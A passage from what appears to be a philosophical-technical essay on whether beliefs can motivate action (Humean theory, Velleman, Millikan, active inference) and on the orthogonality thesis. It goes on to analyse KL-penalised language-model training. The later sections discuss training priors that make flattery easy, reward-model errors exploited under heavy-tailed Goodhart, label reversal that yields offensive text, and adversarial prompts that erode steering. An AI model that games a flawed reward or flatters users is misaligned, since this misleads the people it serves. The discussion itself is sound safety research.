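Premise 3 is harder to defend, since drawing a random number doesn't look much like desiring anything. Junker and colleagues argue against optimistic predictions using the old puzzle of a donkey midway between two equally good bales of hay. If the predictions of going left and going right are equally precise, they argue, nothing in the theory explains how the donkey ever eats. An agent that samples its actions can give each bale a probability of 0.5 and go left because of the draw, without desiring the left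 bale in particular. Junker and colleagues reject a similar answer, that noise in the brain breaks the tie, because they think the options would then no longer be equal. Their objection seems wrong for an agent that samples, because it rates the bales equally before and after the draw. A Humean can still say that the draw explains only why the donkey went left, and that a desire explains why it went to the hay at all.

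### Velleman's standing desire

The philosopher David Velleman treats intentions as beliefs, but his account partly supports the Humean view that belief needs desire to produce action. A diner who says "I'll have the salad" is predicting what she will eat, and the prediction comes true because she makes it. For Velleman, an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that is motivated by a desire for its fulfilment and that the agent understands as such.

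Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, uses the example of an insomniac to explain why the definition includes a desire. The insomniac believes that he won't fall asleep, and he knows that this belief is keeping him awake. His expectation fulfils itself, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. If he believed it because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to say that he intended to.

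A second desire explains why the diner does what she expects. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman argues that people have a standing desire to know what they are doing. Someone who walks into the kitchen and can't remember why will often stop until she remembers. Once the diner expects to have the salad, she would be puzzled by her own behaviour if she ordered soup, so this desire moves her to order the salad. The waiter also expects her to order the salad, but he would still understand his own behaviour if she ordered soup.

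An agent with optimistic predictions has a similar structure, with many particular expectations and one general tendency to reduce prediction error. A Humean could call that tendency a desire not to be surprised, and conclude that the agent has exactly one desire.

As Michael Bratman objected, Velleman's theory makes expectations too powerful, because a woman who expects to trip on a step would have some motive to trip. Velleman could answer that her wish not to fall outweighs that motive, but then an ordinary desire determines which of her expectations she acts on.

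Holton also reports two worries from the philosopher Rae Langton. If a box contains a card that has whatever colour you believe it has, you will be right whether you believe it is red or blue. Langton doubts that anyone could form either belief on this basis, and asks whether it would be proper to, since the card would be fitting the belief instead of the reverse. Optimistic predictions raise the same problem whenever someone moves. A prediction that the hand will be at 10 cm would come true, but so would a prediction of 5 cm, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer one.

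Velleman later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that belongs to part of the mind rather than to the person. In *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he also separates being moved by a motive from responding to a reason, and says Davidson conflated them. An agent can be moved without treating anything as a justification. These changes weaken the support for premise 3, because an aim the person neither feels nor considers may be only a fact about how the mind works.

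### A regress of desires

The woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. A man could share both attitudes and be too depressed to get out of his chair. The spectator argument implies that she must have a further desire that he lacks, perhaps a desire to do whatever will satisfy her desires. But someone else could have that desire too and still not move, so she would need yet another one, and so on without end.

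Lewis Carroll made the parallel point about logic in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. The Tortoise accepts that premise too but still won't draw the conclusion.

The regress stops only if an agent's attitudes at some point cause action without a further attitude. An ordinary reinforcement learner stores probabilities and payoffs, and a line of code then picks the action with the highest expected reward. That line is not itself a payoff. If we allow an agent with beliefs and desires to act by a rule it doesn't represent, we should allow the same for an agent that samples from a posterior or moves to cancel errors. Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands.

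The Humean has a better reply. If desiring something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, then the rule isn't itself a desire, but it determines which of the agent's states function as desires. The prediction of 10 cm disposes the hand to go there while the reflexes are connected, and is only a forecast when they are disconnected. On this view, the agent that acts need not have an extra state, but one of its states motivates action and the spectator's forecast doesn't. The Humean can still distinguish forecasting from motivating action, but has to give up the argument that no single state can do both.

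### States that describe and direct

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some states both describe and direct. She names them after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. A state's function is roughly what earlier states of the same type did that explains why the type persists. A state *directs* if its function is to guide the systems that use it to bring about what it represents. It *describes* if those systems can perform their own functions in the normal way only when what it represents is true. Desires can have the function of bringing about their objects even if most go unfulfilled, just as blinking has the function of protecting the eye although most blinks are unnecessary.

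A hen that finds food calls to her chicks. The call directs them to come and eat, and it also describes where the food is, since coming helps them only if food is there. Millikan supposes that the chicks run when they hear the call, without inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. So the call is not a belief and a desire joined together. Millikan thinks representations that both describe and direct are more primitive than beliefs or desires, because a pure description is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal.

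The Humean theory concerns actions taken as means to an end. A chick that runs at a sound may not be acting for an end, so this is not quite a counterexample to the theory.

Millikan finds the same double role in human language. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" reports a custom and tells the child to follow it. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", people leave and expect each other to leave. If everyone ignores the chair and keeps debating, one can say that the meeting was adjourned and also feel that the chair's words turned out false.

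Intentions are probably another example. Someone who decides to visit her mother on Sunday goes to the station because of that decision. She also treats the visit as a settled fact when she declines a friend's invitation to lunch that day. Millikan suggests that there would have been no evolutionary benefit to storing a second copy of the plan for this purpose.

The probability of 0.93 in the agent that keeps gambling fits this description well, because it matches how often the agent will gamble and also causes the agent to gamble. But the agent calculated it from its forecasts and its preferred distribution, so a Humean can treat it as an intention that comes from a belief and a desire.

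Optimistic predictions fit less well into the category of representations that both describe and direct. The prediction that the hand is at 10 cm directs the reflexes, which move the hand only while the prediction is false. Another part of the brain might also use it to describe where the hand is about to be, for instance to shift the body's weight in time, and then it would resemble an intention. A starving animal's prediction of healthy blood sugar can't serve as a description in this way, because the animal needs an accurate forecast to plan its day. By Millikan's definitions, such a prediction mostly directs.

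Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe the world and direct action, theories that explain representation by function imply that all representations do. If so, calling the rat's expectation a two-way state would not distinguish it from an ordinary belief about trains. One could reply that the objection counts only against those theories, and that the hen's call would still be a good example of a two-way state on some other theory of representation.

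### Stubborn predictions and feelings

Junker and colleagues cite the philosopher Miller Tate, whose account of motivation is based on predictions that no realistic amount of error can revise. Miller Tate wants to explain how a mental state starts an action, guides it and keeps it on course. A state counts as starting an action only if the agent is bound to attempt the action for as long as the state lasts. Seeing a ladder doesn't meet this condition, because a person can see one without trying to climb it.

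Suppose someone intends to pick up a cup. On this account, her intention depends on a firmly held prediction that the cup is, or soon will be, in her hand. More detailed predictions follow from it. Those about how her arm will feel are precise enough to make the arm move, while those about the cup's position and width are imprecise, so what she sees can easily correct them. If somebody nudges the cup, she sees where it went, predicts a different movement and makes it.

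This explains well how people can persist with a movement and adjust it at the same time. It also suggests what the spectator lacks, but stubbornness can't be the whole answer. An astronomer's prediction of the next eclipse is very stubborn, yet she doesn't try to make the eclipse happen. Unlike hers, the prediction about the cup also has a route to the muscles. Miller Tate's theory includes that route, and it assumes that the brain works to reduce prediction error overall. Given the regress, relying on a rule of this kind is no objection. As with the woman who pushed her glass away, we still need to explain why this prediction became the stubborn one.

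Junker and colleagues ask what sets the precision of a person's predictions. If she sets it herself to suit what she wants, the theory relies on desire after all. If something inside her sets it, that looks like a second agent whose choices also need explaining. They think the version of the theory with prior preferences explains a dieter more easily. She can recognise that cake would satisfy some of her preferences and still choose the plan of avoiding it, because that plan has high precision. In the version with only optimistic predictions, she has to stubbornly predict that she won't eat the cake.

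Kiverstein and colleagues argue that feelings help adjust precision. On their account, an agent uses its highest-priority predictions to make emotional sense of its situation. The resulting feelings help determine how much the agent trusts its predictions about the results of acting. Its surroundings then appear more or less inviting depending on what it desires. For example, a bakery may attract a hungry person but not someone who has just had lunch. Krupnik similarly defines desire as an inference from changes in the agent's feelings to the precision of particular plans.

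Feelings can do this without an inner agent to operate them, but that answers only half of the worry. A feeling that makes food attractive to a hungry animal and steers it to the bakery is very close to a desire, especially on theories that tie desire to pleasure. In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys acknowledges that value has a direction that information processing alone seems unable to provide. The paper bases prediction on *homeostasis*, the body's regulation of conditions such as its temperature. This gives the predictions a direction, but the direction comes from what the body needs, not from what the evidence makes likely.

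### Where the goal comes from

The rules in the table are the same whatever the agent's goal is. A program that samples from a posterior will pursue different goals under different rewards, and the same reflexes can move the hand to 5 cm or to 10 cm. The goal must come from somewhere else. A designer supplies it in control as inference and in most agents with prior preferences. The user supplies it to a return-conditioned policy, within the limits of the training data, and evolution and experience supply it in animals.

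In the mountain car, the agent learned its goal from a world that the researchers had built around their chosen target, so the goal came from their choice of what to show it. Had the agent watched the car in the ordinary landscape, the same learning procedure would presumably have taught it that the car rolls to the bottom of the valley and stays there. With the engine switched on, the agent would then have kept the car at the bottom.

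A Humean can still say that the goal belongs to the agent, even though it came from the researchers, just as people want sugar even though evolution gave them the taste for it. But the example does count against the idea that an agent can get its goals just by forming accurate expectations. An optimistic prediction departs from what the evidence supports, so something other than that evidence has to determine the direction of the departure.

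### The desert landscape

Some supporters of active inference would reject the search for a desire altogether. The *free energy principle*, which Friston proposed, holds that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings over time minimises free energy, or at least appears to. Clark described a stark picture of the mind that might follow, in which "there are neither goals nor reward signals as such". This is the *desert landscape*. Clark resisted it, but according to Junker and colleagues, Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

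1. Every system that persists minimises free energy.
2. A mechanism that minimises free energy has no room for goals, rewards or desires.
3. So no system that persists has any.

Junker and colleagues reply that the argument depends on how one reads premise 1. It may mean only that one can describe any persisting system *as if* it minimised free energy. On that reading, the premise applies to rocks and drops of oil as well as people, even though their inner workings have little in common, and it does not specify what those workings contain.

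The two-option example shows that an as-if description reveals little about how an agent chooses. We can describe an agent that always picks Safe as minimising surprise under a model that gives Safe a probability of 0.99, so that picking Safe has a surprise of 0.01 and picking Gamble 4.61. The description fits equally well whether the agent's program stores something like a desire, and looks up odds and payoffs to compare the means, or contains only the instruction to pick Safe.

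If premise 1 is instead a claim about mechanisms, premise 2 needs an argument, and active inference itself seems to be a counterexample. The agent in the blue world minimises variational free energy when it works out where it is, but its separate preference for red still helps determine which rooms it enters.

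## Which goals can be encoded, and what follows for the orthogonality thesis

The agent in the blue world could have preferred blue and still made the same predictions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar claim about intelligent agents in general. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all three while its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach.

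Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, so some combinations of intelligence and goals could be much harder to build than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a modest practical conclusion from the thesis, which is that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal.

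### Why a merger of belief and desire might matter

People often defend the thesis with the Humean theory of motivation. A critic might say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that this belief would move it to act well. On the Humean theory, no belief can do that alone. But if goals are themselves beliefs, the critic has a new argument:

1. An agent's goals are beliefs.
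2. Intelligence makes beliefs more accurate, so very intelligent agents with the same evidence end up with much the same beliefs.
3. So they end up with much the same goals.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if the Humean theory is false. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivating belief, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. It might also have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Someone who thinks active inference has done away with desire could appeal to this last possibility. The thesis would still hold if engineers could build a system with such a mind to pursue whatever goal they chose.

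What counts as surprising depends on the agent's model, as in the dark room problem. So although one could object that a system that minimises surprise can only have goals that reduce surprise, this requirement rules out very few goals until someone specifies the model.

### What each encoding can express

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, outcome $i$ has a finite reward $r_i$, and the highest reward is $r_{\max}$. At a temperature of $\alpha$, a designer can write these rewards as probabilities of success or as a preferred distribution:

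$$p(O = 1 \mid i) = \exp\left(\frac{r_i - r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right), \qquad C_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\alpha)} .$$

The second equation can also be solved for reward. Since $r_i - r_j = \alpha \ln (C_i/C_j)$, any preferred distribution without zeros determines a reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices.

Neither formula depends on which outcomes are good. If the designer reverses the sign of every reward, both still work. For the payoffs in the two-option example, with $\alpha = 1$, they give:

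| Payoff | Success | Success, sign reversed | Preference | Preference, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.114 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.844 | 0.035 |

The reversed agent still believes Gamble has a 0.25 chance of paying 3. But Gamble's mean reward is now −0.75 and Safe's is −1, so under control as inference with the odds held fixed, the agent gambles 56% of the time instead of 44%.

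Absolute prohibitions are harder to express, because they need a probability of exactly 0. If C gives an outcome a probability of 0, its log-preference is minus infinity. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome then scores as badly as a plan that makes it certain, and if every plan carries some chance of it, the agent has no basis for choosing. In exact control as inference, by contrast, giving the outcome no chance of counting as a success barely lowers the score of a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of it.

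If a reward is unbounded, such as 1 for every extra paperclip, there is no highest reward to subtract and no finite sum to divide by. Multiplying $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is again a temperature, by a starting distribution that makes extreme outcomes improbable can help. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the condition that the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the starting distribution must be finite. This average is always finite if there are finitely many outcomes or the reward has an upper limit.

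Suppose the starting probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and more paperclips are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each paperclip is worth 1. At a temperature of 2, each term of the sum is 0.82 times the one before, so the sum is finite. At a temperature of 1, each term is 1.36 times the one before, so the sum is infinite and no distribution expresses the goal. In practice, this is a minor restriction, since a computer can distinguish only finitely many outcomes.

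Some derivations of expected free energy also require the preferred observations to fit the agent's model of how states produce observations. In the weather example, the probability of a clear sky is at most 0.7, even on dry mornings, so under this requirement the agent couldn't give it a preferred probability of 0.95. Storing C as an independent table avoids this restriction.

Return-conditioned policies are the most limited, because they respond reliably only to commands that resemble their training data. No episode of Safe or Gamble returned 5, so a command for 5 has no correct response, and the result depends on how the network extrapolates. Commands for 0 and for 3, which look like opposite goals, both select Gamble. And if the labels record only the return, a user can't ask the agent to finish quickly or to take the left-hand path.

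### Rewarding a language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible reply. To make the replies better, developers commonly train a second network to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then use its score as a reward. If they simply maximised this reward, the model would end up giving only its highest-scoring reply. They therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, $\pi_0$:

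$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) .$$

Here $x$ is a reply, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x) \exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta \ln (\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) .$$

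As with reward plus entropy, any divergence from $\pi^*$ lowers the total, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This is control as inference with the original model as the prior over actions. Dymetman notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the result independently. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat $\pi_0$ as a prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. On their view, the penalty makes fine-tuning an inference problem, and this explains why it works. They note that maximising reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, whereas another method, which minimises a different divergence and isn't reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. That is a good argument for their view of the algorithm. But as with the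 optimality variable, the "evidence" is an assumption that the reply is good, and a model could update on it without learning anything about the world.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the developers reward frankness:

| Reply | Original probability | Reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.900 | 0 | 0.757 | 0.005 |
| Mild criticism | 0.099 | 1 | 0.226 | 0.032 |
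| A list of faults | 0.001 | 3 | 0.017 | 0.963 |

A model that always listed the faults would have a divergence of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, from the original. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty would be 6.9, more than the reward of 3, but with $\beta = 0.25$ it would be only 1.7. The list of faults becomes more probable than praise when $\beta$ falls below $3/\ln 900$, about 0.44, according to a formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025).

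Reversing the rewards is just as legitimate here. With $\beta = 1$, it raises the probability of praise to 0.961, because the original model already favored praise. The prior thus makes flattery easier to encourage than frankness, but a larger reward for frankness or a smaller $\beta$ can overcome this. Only a reply with an original probability of exactly 0 cannot be made likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the general result that if the original model gives every action some probability, the best policy does too.

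The penalty is often very weak in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a commonly used $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two replies that start out equally probable makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. But when two replies earn the same reward, the best policy keeps their original ratio for any $\beta$. For example, if the original model gave one correct proof nine times as often as another, the best policy does too. To counter this, GX-Chen and colleagues gave rarer good replies a higher reward, which made the models they tested better and more varied.

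These results describe the best policy, which training may never reach. A reply with a probability of one in $10^{40}$ won't come up during training, so training will never reward it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with just stopping training early.

The prior doesn't reliably prevent unintended goals either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that the penalty for diverging from the prior fails when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the original model produces a string of nonsense once in $10^{18}$ replies, and the reward network mistakenly gives it a reward of a million. A model trained to produce it once in a thousand replies would gain about 1,000 in average reward,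 while its divergence from the original model would increase by only about 0.03.

A developer can exclude something outright by making the evidence all-or-nothing. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, a chatbot must never swear. Multiplying the original probabilities by 0 for replies that contain a curse and by 1 for the rest, then rescaling, removes the curses and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else. (The paper prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round.)

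### Quality labels as commands

Language models can also take a goal as a command, as return-conditioned policies do. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split their training documents into sentences or lines of code, scored each one automatically, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to predict text together with these markers, and the researchers then prompted it with "good" to generate text. They compare this to the Decision Transformer, which uses a numerical return instead of two labels.

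The models were small, with 124 million parameters. A classifier gave text from an ordinary model an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and text from the labelled model 0.0011. The labelled model did about as well on most tests of ability, but worse on programming problems. Using the labels from the start also helped. On a measure of leaked personal information, the labelled model scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that received feedback only in the second half of its training.

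Because the labelled model learned from both good and bad text, a user could presumably get offensive writing from the same weights by entering "bad". This would reverse the goal without changing what the model has learned about language. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a label in the opposite way. The model learns to predict a marker that appears among unsafe text, and a search procedure then avoids continuations likely to contain it. The model only forecasts the marker, and the search procedure makes it something to avoid.

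A label gives only partial control. When Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts designed to provoke bad text, the labelled model's scores kept getting worse over all ten rounds. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, offer an explanation of why prompts have so much influence. If $f$ is the kind of text and $c$ is the text so far, an ordinary model predicts the next word, $x$, with

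$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c) .$$

The ordinary model has to infer $f$ from $c$, so whoever writes the prompt can change the inferred $f$. Castillo and colleagues instead supply $f$ through a separate input that the prompt can't overwrite. Under the revision test, $f$ is a belief in the ordinary model but can be a fixed goal in theirs.

Their model has 844 labels, built from features found in another model's internal activity, and the user can mark each one as wanted or unwanted. Under adversarial prompts, the model kept 92% of its steering, measured by how strongly the chosen concept appeared in its replies. Two ordinary models that received their instructions in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. But an attacker who could write directly into the model's internals removed most of the steering.

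These methods are also limited because developers have to choose the labels before training. If they later want to control something that no combination of labels describes, they have to start again, though the larger vocabulary makes this less likely. When nobody sets the labels, Castillo and colleagues' model predicts them for the next stretch of text and conditions on its own prediction, so the input that would otherwise hold a command holds a forecast.

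### Goals that come from a history

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from their training text. Heylighen adds that intelligence without values would face the *frame problem*, because there are far too many possible consequences to consider and values pick out the relevant ones.

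Heylighen is right that the training text matters, since it supplies the prior that made flattery easy to produce. But learning values from text means, at least at first, learning to predict what people with those values write. Cruel people write too, and a model trained with quality labels also learns from their text. The frame problem does suggest that an agent needs some way to ignore what doesn't matter, but the goal that determines what matters need not be a human one and could be, for example, counting grains of sand.

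Bostrom can also accept that systems built from human text will usually have somewhat human goals. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* suggests that one could predict the goals of a digital copy of a human brain from the person it copied. A language model inherits more loosely from people, and what it inherits includes their writing about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that such writing can make models behave well or badly in the ways it describes. If so, different stories about AI could produce models with different goals, whether or not the stories were true.

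The critic's argument starts from the premise that goals are beliefs. In control as inference and in active inference with fixed preferences, better evidence improves the forecasts but doesn't change the goal, so the argument doesn't apply and the orthogonality thesis is unaffected. With optimistic predictions, an agent that lets the evidence correct its goal gives up that goal without gaining a better one.

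The argument is stronger for agents that learn their preferences by counting. Two such agents with the same starting counts and the same experiences will have the same preferences, so their goals can't vary independently of what they have observed. This does limit their goals, because such an agent won't come to prefer something it has never seen to something it sees every day. But equally intelligent agents can still have different goals if their experiences differ, as with the agents that learned to prefer holes even though falling into a hole doesn't make holes good.

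To connect intelligence with goodness, the critic needs the other view of desire, on which wanting something is believing that it would be good. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, much of the range of agents Bostrom describes is impossible. Bostrom answers that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. The objection has some force against an agent that understands everything else, since such an agent would be odd if it missed only moral truths. But to plan around people, an agent needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, not whether those beliefs are correct. And none of the encodings makes moral beliefs motivating. An agent with prior preferences could be certain that feeding a hungry child would be good, while its preferred distribution gave that outcome a probability of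 0.01.
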